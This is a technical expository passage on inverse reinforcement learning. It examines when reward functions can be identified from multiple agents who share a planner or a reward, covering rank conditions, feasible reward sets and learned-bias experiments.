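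Poiani and colleagues show that observing an additional expert doesn't help identify the reward if that expert behaves exactly like the optimal one. A bound on how far an expert's return falls short of optimal doesn't help either if no policy could exceed it, such as a bound of 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without the optimal expert and rely entirely on declared bounds. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its bound, so the set can never grow as demonstrators join. For non-negative rewards that add up to 1, they prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

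declared bound < (share of time spent on new state-action pairs) / (number of pairs seen before)

For example, suppose earlier demonstrators visited ten pairs and the new one spends half its time elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under a reward function that gives 0.1 for each of the ten pairs and nothing for any other, but the new one loses 0.05. A declared bound below 0.05 on the new demonstrator's loss therefore excludes this reward function. No such bound can exclude the constant reward function, because no policy loses anything under it, and Kim and colleagues need extra measures to deal with it.

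The bounds must come from information other than the behaviour. If all the drivers had the opposite goal, the best professional would be the worst driver, but the records of their driving would be the same.

### Agents who share a planner

The *shared-planner assumption* is that the agents decide in the same way and differ in what they want. One planner p must therefore satisfy p(R_i) = π_i for all N agents. A planner can be any map from reward functions to policies, but it must always return the same policy for the same reward function. A list of reward functions therefore fits the behaviour if and only if agents with different policies have different reward functions. Given such a list, we can define p to send each R_i to π_i and every other reward function to any policy.

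If two agents behave differently, this condition rules out the indifferent planner, which would have made them behave alike. No single agent's behaviour in one environment could rule it out. The greedy and anti-greedy planners remain possible, because under either one, agents who behave differently have different reward functions.

The two-state example from the smoker's case illustrates how weak the condition is. It has 81 reward functions, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways to assign them to two people. If the two people behave differently, 6,480 of these assignments remain, and all 81 reward functions are still possible for either person considered alone.

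Similar behaviour is slightly more informative. Suppose an observer initially treats all planners as equally likely and assumes that each person's reward function is drawn at random from the 81 possibilities. The chance that two people have the same reward function is 1 in 81. If they behave identically, it rises to 1 in 21, because a quarter of all planners return the observed policy for a given reward function, but only a sixteenth return it for both of two different reward functions. This gives the observer some evidence that the two people have the same reward function, but no evidence of which one it is.

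These results depend on the agents sharing an environment. If Anna chooses at home and Ben in a restaurant, an unrestricted planner can work in unrelated ways in the two places. Even the indifferent planner becomes possible again, since it can return Anna's policy at home and Ben's in the restaurant, whatever either of them wants. This is why Shah and colleagues, who assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, also restrict the planner to be simple.

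If the agents share both a planner and a reward function, p(R) has to equal all N policies, so everyone must behave alike in the same environment. Without restrictions on the planner, this is the only one of the four cases that behaviour can refute. With a hundred recorded evenings each for Anna and Ben, the gap between 88 and 73 percent would be about 2.7 standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence that they differ in something, but it wouldn't show whether they differ in what they want or in how they decide. Someone could still defend the assumption by arguing that their environments differed, for example if Ben's cake was stale. If everyone behaves alike, observing N agents is no better than observing one of them for longer.

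### Exchanging goals without changing behaviour

Observing two or three agents that share a planner shows what the planner does with only two or three reward functions. Observing a much larger population in many environments still leaves more than one explanation of the agents' behaviour.

Let p(w, R) be the policy that the shared planner returns in environment w for reward function R. Let σ be any one-to-one exchange of reward functions, meaning a rule that shuffles them so that each takes the place of exactly one. Define a new planner p′ by

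p′(w, σ(R)) = p(w, R)

Because σ is one-to-one, this gives p′ exactly one policy for each environment and reward function. If we replace p with p′ and each agent's reward function R_i with σ(R_i), the new explanation predicts the policy p′(w, σ(R_i)) in every environment w. This equals p(w, R_i), the policy the agent actually follows. Replacing the planner and reward functions in this way is called a *relabelling*.

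The relabelling σ(R) = −R reverses all signs. Shah and colleagues mention it as a reason why a shared planner is not enough. σ could equally well exchange "wants cake" with "wants fruit" and leave everything else unchanged. The 81 reward functions in the two-state example have 81! relabellings, or about 5.8 × 10¹²⁰.

Suppose a population has one agent for each of the 81 reward functions, and no two agents behave alike in every environment. Any explanation must then give the agents 81 different reward functions, so the possible explanations are exactly the relabellings. All of them fit the observed behaviour, even though the observer has seen the planner respond to every reward function in every environment.

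Knowing the true reward functions of some agents would not identify those of the others. If the observer knew them for 40 of these agents, σ would have to leave those 40 in place but could still shuffle the other 41 in about 3.3 × 10⁴⁹ ways. To infer the unknown goals from the known ones, the observer has to assume that the planner treats both sets of goals similarly.

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) analyses a related problem in statistical models where a generator turns hidden values into data. A change in the hidden values can cancel a change in the generator, so that the distribution of the data stays the same. In a population of agents, the reward functions are the hidden values and the planner is the generator. Assumptions about the hidden values can rule out some of these changes. For instance, an observer who knew that most people in a town like cake, and saw most of them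 eat it, could reject the reversed explanation.

Limits on the planner can also rule out relabellings. An observer who allows only planners from some class can reject any relabelling whose new planner p′ falls outside that class, but not the others. With only a few agents, other explanations may remain too.

Suppose the class contains the Boltzmann planners in which Anna, Ben and Carla share one α, positive or negative. Their tastes must then be in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1, so Anna and Carla have opposite tastes, but the observer cannot tell which of them likes cake. If α has to be positive, Anna likes cake and Carla prefers fruit. If α has to be 1, the differences in value are exactly 2, 1 and −1. If each person may instead have a different α but all must be positive, the observer can test the assumption that they share a reward. Three people with the same taste would all take cake more than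 half the time or all take it less than half the time, but Anna and Ben take it more than half the time and Carla takes it less.

Within such a class, a shared planner leaves far fewer possibilities to rule out. A thousand people would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs if each person's α could be positive or negative independently, but only two if they all share one α. One reliable fact about one person, such as that Anna likes cake, is then enough to fix the sign, and so the direction of everyone's tastes. The other 999 people's behaviour cannot supply that fact.

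### Simplicity with many agents

A preference for simple explanations did not rule out the degenerate decompositions of a single policy, but it might seem more promising for a population, because an explanation has to describe a shared planner only once. Suppose a sensible planner takes a million bits to describe and each person's reward function takes a thousand. The explanation for 10,000 people then takes 11 million bits. Describing their policies one at a time, at about a million bits each, would take 10 billion.

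However, degenerate explanations can make the same saving. Take the shortest program that outputs a shared planner and N reward functions that fit the behaviour. Add an instruction to apply the planner to each reward function in turn, which produces all N policies. Then add instructions to output the greedy planner and, for each policy, the reward function that goes with it. The added instructions form a loop, which is as long for 3 people as for 10,000. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, we get

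K(greedy planner and its N reward functions) ≤ K(shortest joint explanation) + c

where c does not depend on N. If the sensible explanation is the shortest and c is 100 bits, the greedy explanation for 10,000 people takes at most 11,000,100 bits. This extends Armstrong's argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, where the constant for one person does not depend on the true planner and reward function.

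Reversing all the signs also adds only a fixed number of bits. Something like the indifferent planner is still possible too. Each person gets a different constant reward function, so nobody cares about anything, and the planner uses the constant to look up that person's policy.

Data can usually overcome a fixed head start. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time provides about 0.03 bits of evidence per toss against the hypothesis that it is fair, so 10,000 tosses would outweigh a head start of 100 bits. But the sensible and greedy explanations predict the same behaviour from every agent, so observing more agents provides no evidence for one over the other. The sensible explanation might still be the shortest, as it might be for one agent, but more agents cannot increase its lead beyond c.

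A large population affects how the shortest program is organised, though perhaps not in a helpful way. A short program will describe what people have in common once and their differences separately. But nearly everyone shares some goals, such as avoiding pain, and some errors are individual, such as one person's habit of underestimating how long train journeys take. An observer who took the common part to be the planner and the individual part to be the reward function would mistake avoiding pain for a reflex and that person's late arrivals for a preference.

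### Restricted description languages

Practical learning systems do not search through all possible programs. In a note introducing Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly generalise to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models. He still thinks it suggests that those methods would fail too.

Observing more agents can count against the greedy explanation if the language for describing reward functions is restricted. Suppose a language describes reward functions as weights on ten features of a meal, such as sweetness, cost and healthiness, and the ten weights take 100 bits. Any reward function that does not fit this pattern needs a separate entry for every state. With 1,000 states and two actions, the greedy planner's reward function for one person would take about 1,000 bits. If the language also cannot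 express the loop that computes these reward functions from the policies, the extra 900 bits apply to each person separately, for a total of 9 million bits for 10,000 people.

They do not count against the reversed one, because negative weights take as many bits as positive weights. A designer can exclude it by leaving "choose the worst" out of the language, but behaviour gives no reason to do so.

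Choosing the features involves a similar decision. A designer who includes sweetness and health but leaves out "doing what I always do" has decided that a habit is not a goal. That is probably right for Carla, but it would be wrong for a monk who eats plain food because he values keeping to a rule.

People disagree about how many such decisions a learner needs. In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, a commenter argues that one example is enough to reject the theory that everything he does is a mistake. He picked up a knife and made a sandwich, so under that theory he must have wanted to stab himself instead. Armstrong agrees that a few simple statements exclude the standard degenerate explanations. But he expects many other wrong explanations to remain that are simpler than the right one, and he says that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right reward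 function by hand. The commenter replies that each example removes a large share of the harmful candidates rather than just one.

The commenter's case is stronger if people share a planner and the observer allows only planners that reverse everyone's goals or nobody's. One sandwich is then evidence against the hypothesis that the whole population's goals are reversed. It would not be evidence against a relabelling that swaps the wish to smoke with the wish to quit and leaves knives and sandwiches unchanged.

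## Assuming that all agents want the same thing

Knowing that agents share a goal doesn't help an observer identify it if each agent may plan in any way at all. Most work on the shared-reward assumption therefore starts by assuming that every agent plans in the same way and that the observer knows exactly how. Differences in the agents' circumstances then help the observer identify the goal, because the same goal has to explain different behaviour in each circumstance.

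### What one expert leaves open

The standard agent in this work is an *entropy-regularised* expert, who maximises her reward plus a bonus, scaled by λ, for keeping her behaviour random. She follows the Boltzmann rule with α = 1/λ, provided that Q includes the bonuses she expects later.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out in 2021 which reward functions such an expert could have. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result and build on it. Let π(a|s) be the expert's policy, γ her discount factor, and T(s′|s, a) the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then makes π her best policy and v(s) the long-run value of each state:

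r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The observer can see π but not v, so the reward function has one unknown number for every state. This is the ambiguity due to potential shaping, with v as the potential.

Suppose two sisters, Dina and Eva, each divide their time between a flat in town and a cabin by a lake. Every evening, each sister either stays where she is or sets out for the other place, where she spends the next evening. Both value an evening at the lake at 1 and an evening in town at 0, and setting out reduces their reward by 1. Both have a λ of 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, Eva stays on 84 percent of her evenings at the lake and 59 percent of her evenings in town.

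An observer who sees only Eva can choose any v. If they choose one that makes the lake worth 2 less than the town in the long run, the formula gives a reward function under which staying in town is worth 0.65 more than staying at the lake, and Eva loses 2.65 by leaving the lake and gains 0.65 by leaving town. This reward function is odd, but it predicts her behaviour exactly.

### Adding a second expert

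Suppose a second expert has the same reward function but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. The formula must give the same reward for both, so for every state and action

[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

The observer knows everything on the right and every coefficient on the left. What remains is a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so at least one degree of freedom always survives. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts determine the reward function up to a constant if and only if nothing else survives, which means that the matrix of coefficients has rank

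2 × (number of states) − 1

Cao and his co-authors had already given an equivalent condition, but it covered all possible pairs of value functions, and they did not check it in their own experiments. A computer can calculate a rank directly. With three experts, the required rank is one less than three times the number of states.

The condition becomes simpler if the two experts differ only in their discount factors. For each action, list the probabilities of moving between states as a matrix, and subtract the matrices of the other actions from that of the first. The differences, stacked on top of each other, must have a rank one less than the number of states. Dina and Eva have two actions:

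T(stay) − T(travel) = [1 0; 0 1] − [0 1; 1 0] = [1 −1; −1 1]

The second row is the negative of the first, so the rank is 1. With two states, that is exactly enough.

Suppose Dina's discount factor is 0, so she cares only about tonight. In either place, she stays on 73 percent of evenings, so the log-odds of staying are 1 and staying is worth 1 more to her than setting out. We cannot tell from her behaviour which place she prefers, because travelling changes only where she will be tomorrow.

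Eva's log-odds of staying are 1.645 at the lake and 0.355 in town. At the lake they exceed Dina's by 0.645, and only Eva's concern for the future can explain the difference. Since she discounts tomorrow by half, being at the lake must be worth 0.645/0.5 = 1.29 more to her in the long run than being in town. Applying the formula to the action "stay" in each place gives the difference in reward:

log(0.838) − log(0.588) + (1 − 0.5) × 1.29 = 0.355 + 0.645 = 1

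An evening at the lake is worth 1 more than an evening in town, which is correct. If both sisters had had a discount factor of 0.5, they would have behaved identically, and the second sister's behaviour would have added no information.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that the two experts can be a single agent, observed before and after her environment changes, as long as her goals stay the same. They consider this case especially relevant to economics and finance.

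### When the discount factor is unknown

The calculation used Eva's discount factor, which nobody can observe. If the observer believes it is 0.9, the same log-odds imply a long-run difference of 0.717 between the two places, and he concludes that a lake evening is worth only 0.43 more than a town evening. If he believes it is 0.25, he concludes that a lake evening is worth 2.29 more. Both answers reproduce the behaviour of both sisters perfectly.

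If the sisters share a reward function and a value of λ, each sister's two log-odds must add up to the same total, and they do (1 + 1 and 1.645 + 0.355). But the total does not depend on the discount factor, so this check cannot detect a wrong discount factor.

Econometricians encountered this problem long before IRL researchers did. Rawat and Rust cite Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, for the result that choices alone do not determine all three of the reward function, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about the environment. Researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that data can determine it if the researcher restricts the reward function in certain ways. Rawat and Rust also mention a result by Yao and colleagues (2024), in which experts with different planning horizons reveal both their rewards and their discount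 factors. That result cannot hold everywhere, because in the sisters' world each new relative adds one number to the data and one unknown discount factor.

Beliefs matter just as much, since T must describe the transitions the agent expects. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If Eva wrongly thought that the road to the lake was often closed, her reluctance to set out from town would look like indifference to the lake. In a few cases, researchers know the agent's goal and can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving, so the researchers could infer what the players believed about their own serves.

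A different remedy needs only one expert. Magnac and Thesmar assumed that the researcher knows the reward of one action in each state. Kang proves that the policy then determines all the other rewards, if the discount factor and the transitions are also known. Rust's well-known model of a bus garage, for example, takes the cost of replacing an engine as given. Kang calls the known-reward assumption a normalisation that does not restrict preferences, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous".

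The sisters' case suggests that both are partly right. Suppose the observer assumes that setting out is worth 0 from either place, when it is really worth −1 from town. He can still fit Eva's behaviour perfectly, but he concludes that a lake evening is worth 0.67 more than a town evening. As with any potential shaping, this is harmless until the journey or the road changes.

### Things that nobody can influence

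A variable is *exogenous* if the agent's actions don't affect it, as with the weather, customer demand or movements of the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the environment contains such a variable, the reward function can't be identified from any number of entropy-regularised experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

Adding 10 to every reward on rainy days would give the sisters no reason to act differently, because they cannot control the weather. Their behaviour can therefore show whether rain makes the lake less attractive compared with the town, but not how much they mind the rain itself.

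This is harmless for predicting the sisters, but it matters to anyone who can influence more than the agents could. For example, a firm cannot influence demand, so its investments do not show how much it would gain overall from a stronger market, which a government choosing between a stimulus and a tax cut might want to know.

For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also consider the more modest aim of finding a reward function that yields the best policy in one particular new environment. They prove that every reward function compatible with the observed experts will do this if and only if observing an expert in the new environment would not have ruled out any of those reward functions. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

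In their experiments on 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as identification requires. It was also high enough in a grid of 100 squares where random steps replaced the intended ones 40 percent of the time for one expert and 20 percent for the other. It was high enough again when both experts had the same noise and differed only in their discount factors.

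Rolland and colleagues then added wind to the grid, which blows the agent one extra square in a random direction. The reward function was no longer identifiable. Each added expert who faced different winds narrowed down the possible reward functions, but adding more than four experts made no difference. Four were also enough to find the best policy under any other distribution of winds. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

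The last test used a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, identification requires a rank of 799, and two firms facing different amounts of fluctuation gave only 552. The recovered reward function still predicted the behaviour of a third firm, whose productivity fluctuated at least fifteen times as much. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the weights exactly. None of these three terms depends on productivity alone, so the restriction removes an ambiguity that would remain however many firms were observed.

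In real applications, the transition probabilities are estimates, and a small error in them can make an insufficient rank look sufficient. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin based on the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close the rank is to falling short. This value must exceed ε√(2A) times the larger discount factor, where A is the number of actions and ε is the largest error in any transition matrix. With two actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 1.8ε.

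### What the rank condition leaves out

All the experts in these experiments are simulated and obey the entropy-regularised rule, so the experiments confirm the algebra but do not test whether people behave this way. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that humans do not follow this idealised model. They show that their results also hold with any other strongly convex function in place of the entropy bonus, but the observer has to know which function it is.

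The rank condition does not contain λ, and every equation still holds if we change the signs of λ, both value functions and the reward function together. As with the cake and fruit choices, the behaviour therefore also fits a reversed reading, in which Dina and Eva hate the lake, enjoy travelling and consistently choose badly. Observing more sisters with more discount factors would eliminate every other alternative to the true reward function, but only the assumption that λ is positive excludes this one.

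### Experts who make mistakes

An agent's feasible reward set depends on how the observer thinks the agent plans. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three common models, in which the agent always chooses optimally, is entropy-regularised, or applies the Boltzmann rule to the optimal action values. Each model gives a different set, and each set contains more than one reward function.

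Someone who has to act must then choose within the set. They can pick any member, prepare for the worst member, or average over the set. Averaging requires a judgement about how plausible each member is, and even treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally plausible favours some policies over others before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli construct weightings without this bias and give a formula for the average reward function.

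With several imperfect agents, the observer also needs to know how far to trust each one. Poiani and colleagues assumed that one expert is optimal and that the observer knows a limit on how far each of the others falls short. Other methods estimate each agent's skill from the data. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues did this for imitation learning in 2022, and Beliaev and Pedarsani extended the idea to IRL in 2025. According to Kim and colleagues, these methods give more reliable demonstrators more influence over the learned reward.

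Without an outside standard, however, reliability can only mean agreement with the other agents. Suppose four drivers share a destination and repeatedly choose between two roads. Three take the left road 90 percent of the time, and the fourth takes the right road 90 percent of the time. A simple version of the method gives all four the same reward function and each a reliability of zero or more. It can fit three drivers perfectly by assuming the left road is better, or only the fourth by assuming the right road is better, and it has to treat the rest as choosing at random. The first explanation fits the data much better, so the method prefers it. But if the three are using an old map, the method will rate the only driver with a new one as having no skill.

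### Intersecting feasible reward sets

Kim and colleagues need neither an optimal expert nor an estimate of anyone's skill, only a declared limit on each demonstrator's loss. Write ε_k for demonstrator k's limit and L_k(r) for what she loses under reward function r, compared with the best possible policy. The joint feasible set is then

{ r : L_k(r) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k }

where rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. Besides the sufficient condition for shrinkage described earlier, they give an exact one. A new demonstrator shrinks the set if and only if her declared limit is smaller than her largest loss under any reward function still in it.

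A smaller set is useful only if it gets closer to the right reward functions. Kim and colleagues measure this by the most that the truly best policy could lose under any reward function left in the set, which they call the gap. They prove two upper bounds on it.

The first bound applies when somebody is close to optimal:

gap ≤ (distance from the demonstrator to the best policy) + (her declared limit)

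The distance adds up the differences in the share of time that the two spend on each state-action pair. The observer may use whichever demonstrator, or mixture of demonstrators, gives the smallest total. Suppose there is one choice between two options, and a demonstrator with a declared limit of 0.1 takes the better one 90 percent of the time. The distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the gap is at most 0.3. (Working it out directly gives 0.11.)

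The second bound needs no demonstrator who is close to optimal. Let r̃ be a wrong reward function, under which the truly best policy loses more than δ. Suppose that for every such r̃ there are a demonstrator k and a reward function r′ that meet these conditions:

- The best policy really is best under r′.
- Going from r′ to r̃ raises the return of the best policy by more than it raises the return of demonstrator k.
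- Under r′, demonstrator k loses almost as much as her declared limit allows, to within δ.

The gap is then at most δ. Suppose instead that the best policy lost more than δ under r̃. Demonstrator k's loss under r̃ is the sum of three parts: the best policy's loss under r̃, which is more than δ; her extra loss relative to the best policy under r′, which is at least ε_k − δ; and the change in that extra loss from r′ to r̃, which is at least zero. The sum exceeds ε_k, so her declared limit excludes r̃.

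A driver who knows one shortcut but chooses poor routes everywhere else can therefore still help by excluding reward functions that assign the wrong value to that shortcut. But the third condition is hard to meet. If a cautious designer declares generous limits, those limits exceed the true losses, and the guarantee weakens as the gap grows.

### Comparison with other methods

Kim and colleagues prove that two standard methods can fail badly on data for which their own first bound is arbitrarily small. The first is maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all demonstrators as entropy-regularised experts with preset reliabilities and picks the reward function that best fits the combined data. Suppose one careful demonstrator takes the better of two options 99 percent of the time and three careless ones always take the other. With equal reliabilities, the method ranks the worse option higher. Assigning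 the careless demonstrators lower reliabilities helps, but however low these are, enough careless demonstrators will outweigh the careful one. The feasible set avoids this problem because a declared limit of 1 on each careless demonstrator excludes no reward functions, while a limit of 0.01 on the careful one excludes almost all those that favour the worse option.

The other method learns from rankings of demonstrators. In the counterexample, one demonstrator always takes the best of three options, two mediocre ones nearly always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The data contain three comparisons, which correctly rank each of the first three demonstrators above the bad one. Because two of the three winners favour the second option, the method gives that option all the reward. The example depends on the data lacking a comparison between the best demonstrator and a mediocre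 one, which would be enough to put the best option first.

Kim and colleagues ran experiments on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals that serve as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knows them all. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single portal that no one else knows. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model had to score a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool.

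| Test | Measure | Feasible sets | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, demonstrators of rising skill (1 → 20) | Loss of the best policy under the learned reward | 0.428 → 0.002 | 0.594 → 0.330 |
| Grid, one portal each (1 → 20) | Loss of the best policy under the learned reward | 0.389 → 0.043 | 0.564 → 0.550 |
| Arithmetic with tools (1 → 5) | Share of correct solutions scored higher | 0.637 → 0.752 | 0.323 on average |

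The second row is the most impressive, because no demonstrator in it is any good overall. On the arithmetic test, maximum entropy did worse than a constant reward, which would score 0.5 by Kim and colleagues' calculation. But this result is harder to interpret, because the demonstrators failed in an artificial way, by writing "unknown" in place of any tool they could not use. The feasible-set method also received a solution with "unknown" in every line as an example of bad work, which the maximum-entropy objective does not use.

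That example concerns the method's second assumption, that some baseline policy is much worse than the average demonstrator. No limit can exclude the constant reward function, so Kim and colleagues pick the reward function under which the average demonstrator outperforms the baseline by the most. They suggest using random behaviour as the baseline if no natural one exists.

### What the declared limit decides

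A declared limit on the smoker's losses can rule out a reward function by assumption. She smokes on 88 percent of evenings. If each evening is one choice, and smoking is worth 1 and refraining 0, she loses an average of 0.12 per evening. If the values are reversed, she loses 0.88. Any limit of at least 0.12 but less than 0.88 therefore keeps the first reward function and excludes the second.

An advantage is that the limit need not be accurate to do this. Hardly anyone would dispute that racing drivers or people using a calculator do better than the reverse of what they intend. In the smoker's case, however, that is the question at issue. An observer who declares a limit of 0.2 has decided that the smoker wants to smoke. An observer who wants to allow for the possibility that she wants to quit must declare at least 0.88, and then both reward functions remain.

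A wrong limit may also go unnoticed. If her true goal is to quit, a limit of 0.2 excludes her true reward function and leaves a set of others that fit her behaviour well. Adding demonstrators never produces a contradiction that would reveal the mistake, because the constant reward function satisfies any set of limits. Suppose one person takes cake 90 percent of the time, another takes fruit 90 percent of the time, and both have a declared limit of 0.1. The remaining reward functions value cake and fruit almost equally, and the observer cannot tell from them which limit was wrong. Kim and colleagues optionally let the observer specify a known difference in performance between two demonstrators, which excludes the constant reward function and could expose such a conflict.

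The limits are often unknown, so Kim and colleagues recommend starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on separate validation data. For the smoker, tightening would first rule out the wish to quit, at 0.88, because she makes the most mistakes under that reading. The validation data could prevent this only if they contained an independent measure of what is good for her.

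This method cannot detect errors that all the demonstrators share, even if every limit is correct. Suppose that everyone takes a slow road where a fast one exists, and loses 0.1 by doing so. A reward function that favours the slow road for its own sake makes them all optimal, so no limit can exclude it. The second bound does not apply either, because switching to this reward function helps the demonstrators more than it helps the best policy. The grid with one portal each has a mild version of the problem. When only ten demonstrators have joined, ten portals are still unknown to all of them, and later demonstrators improve the result because they know those portals. But an observer would learn no more from a thousand smokers with the same weakness than from one.

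## Assuming that all agents plan in the same way

If agents share a weakness but want different things, the weakness may be easier to recognise. Suppose fifty walkers leave a station for fifty different places. Nearly all of them stop at the first pond, café or viewpoint on the way, spend the day there and never arrive. An observer who saw only the walker at the pond would conclude she likes ponds. To an observer who saw all fifty, it would seem far more likely that the walkers give in to whatever is near than that each happens to love whatever came first on her path.

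Shah and colleagues tested this reasoning on simulated agents. They considered one person with many goals, which is formally the same problem as many agents who share a planner, because in both cases the learner has a list of environments and a policy for each. It is easier to assume a constant planner for one person than for many, since people differ in their biases. But Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong even for one person, who may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

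### Three assumptions

Their Assumption 1 is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This is a meaningful constraint only if the planner is also simple. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said that he could not write down a formal meaning for the assumption. The code uses one neural network to plan in every environment, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

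Assumption 1 still allows the reversed reward, under which the walkers share a planner that takes each of them to the nearest thing she dislikes. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- **Assumption 2a.** The demonstrator is close to optimal.
- **Assumption 2b.** The learner knows the demonstrator's reward function in some of the tasks.

Filan points out that economists can come close to satisfying Assumption 2b, unrealistic as it may sound, by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. However, this holds only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, and how people weigh probabilities is part of the planner that the learner has to infer.

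### Learning a planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues use a *value iteration network*. Its layers imitate value iteration, a standard algorithm that finds the best policy by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of the states around it. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each action. The learner can calculate how a small change to the network's weights or to the reward function would affect those probabilities, so it can adjust either one in small steps until the predicted actions match the demonstrator's.

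Under Assumption 2b, some tasks have known reward functions. The learner first trains the network on those tasks, then freezes the network and adjusts the reward function in each remaining task.

Without any known rewards (Assumption 2a), the learner takes three steps:

1. It simulates optimal agents in random environments and trains the network to imitate them.
2. It freezes the network and fits a reward function to each of the demonstrator's policies.
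3. Starting from these results, it adjusts the network and the reward functions together to improve the fit.

The method uses Assumption 2a only to set the starting point, so the assumption's influence depends on details such as how long the third step runs. Filan asked why the method did not instead penalize the learner for moving away from the optimal planner. Shah replied that starting from the optimal planner was the first approach he had thought of, and agreed that a penalty would be easier to control.

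The second step also affects what the learner can identify as a bias. The learner attributes everything it can to the reward function before the network starts to change. Given the smoker who smokes on 88 percent of evenings, it would probably infer that she wants to smoke and sometimes fails to. In the experiments, rewards depend only on where the agent is, not on what it does there. This rules out the greedy decomposition, which rewards each action because the agent takes it, and leaves some of the behaviour for the planner to explain.

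### The experiment

The simulated demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. They could step in four directions or stay put, and a step sometimes went sideways by accident. There were six kinds:

- an optimal agent
- a "naive" hyperbolic discounter, who does not foresee that a small reward on the way will tempt it
- a "sophisticated" one, who foresees this and takes a detour
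- a myopic agent, who considers only nearby rewards
- an overconfident agent, who underestimates the chance of an accidental step
- an underconfident agent, who overestimates it

Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, it knew the reward function for 7,000 of them and had to infer it for the other 1,000.

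Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by having an optimal planner pursue it and measuring how much true reward the planner earned, as a percentage of the maximum. A random reward function would score about zero, because good and bad squares are equally common. They also tested how often the learned planner and reward function together predicted the demonstrator's action in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The table averages their results over the demonstrators.

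| How the learner treats the planner | Score, six noise-free demonstrators | Score, six noisy demonstrators | Score, all twelve | Actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 87 | 47 | 67.0 | 59% |
| Assumes it is Boltzmann | 75 | 85 | 79.7 | 59% |
| Learns it from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 89.5 | 60% |
| Learns it jointly with the rewards, optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86.4 | 61% |
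| Alternates between planner and rewards, optimal start | 84 | 86 | 85.0 | 61% |
| Learns it jointly with the rewards, no optimal start | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 69% |
| Alternates between planner and rewards, no optimal start | −4 | −4 | −3.9 | 61% |
| Computes optimal planning exactly, without a network | 96 | 48 | 71.9 | 24% |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the two versions with an optimal start. For an optimal demonstrator, the main text reports a score of 86.2 for joint learning, but the appendix lists that score under alternating learning and reports 88.5 for joint learning. Whichever is right, both versions average about 85 or 86 across all the demonstrators.

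### What the optimal start contributes

All four versions without known rewards learned from the same number of demonstrations, produced by one planner pursuing thousands of different goals. They recovered about 85 percent of the available reward with an optimal start and nothing without it. The optimal start is an assumption, because it contains no information about the demonstrator. Varied goals, a shared planner and a network's preference for simple functions were not enough to replace it.

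Once the assumption was in place, the demonstrations helped somewhat. A learner that stops before the third step assumes an optimal planner and averages 67.0. Completing the third step raises the average to 86.4. But almost all of the improvement comes from the noisy demonstrators, for which the learned planner does about as well as an assumed Boltzmann planner. It seems to have learned mainly how random the demonstrator was, with little sign that it learned the systematic biases.

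Known rewards helped more. For the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, the learner with known rewards scored 98.5 and 98.8, while the one that assumed a Boltzmann planner scored 77.3 and 74.5. But for the overconfident agents, joint learning from an optimal start did better than learning from known rewards, probably because the version with known rewards did not have that start.

The grids may also have been too easy to reveal much about biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a noise-free demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the learner where that square is, however strange the route. An agent that goes there and stays will earn nearly the maximum reward.

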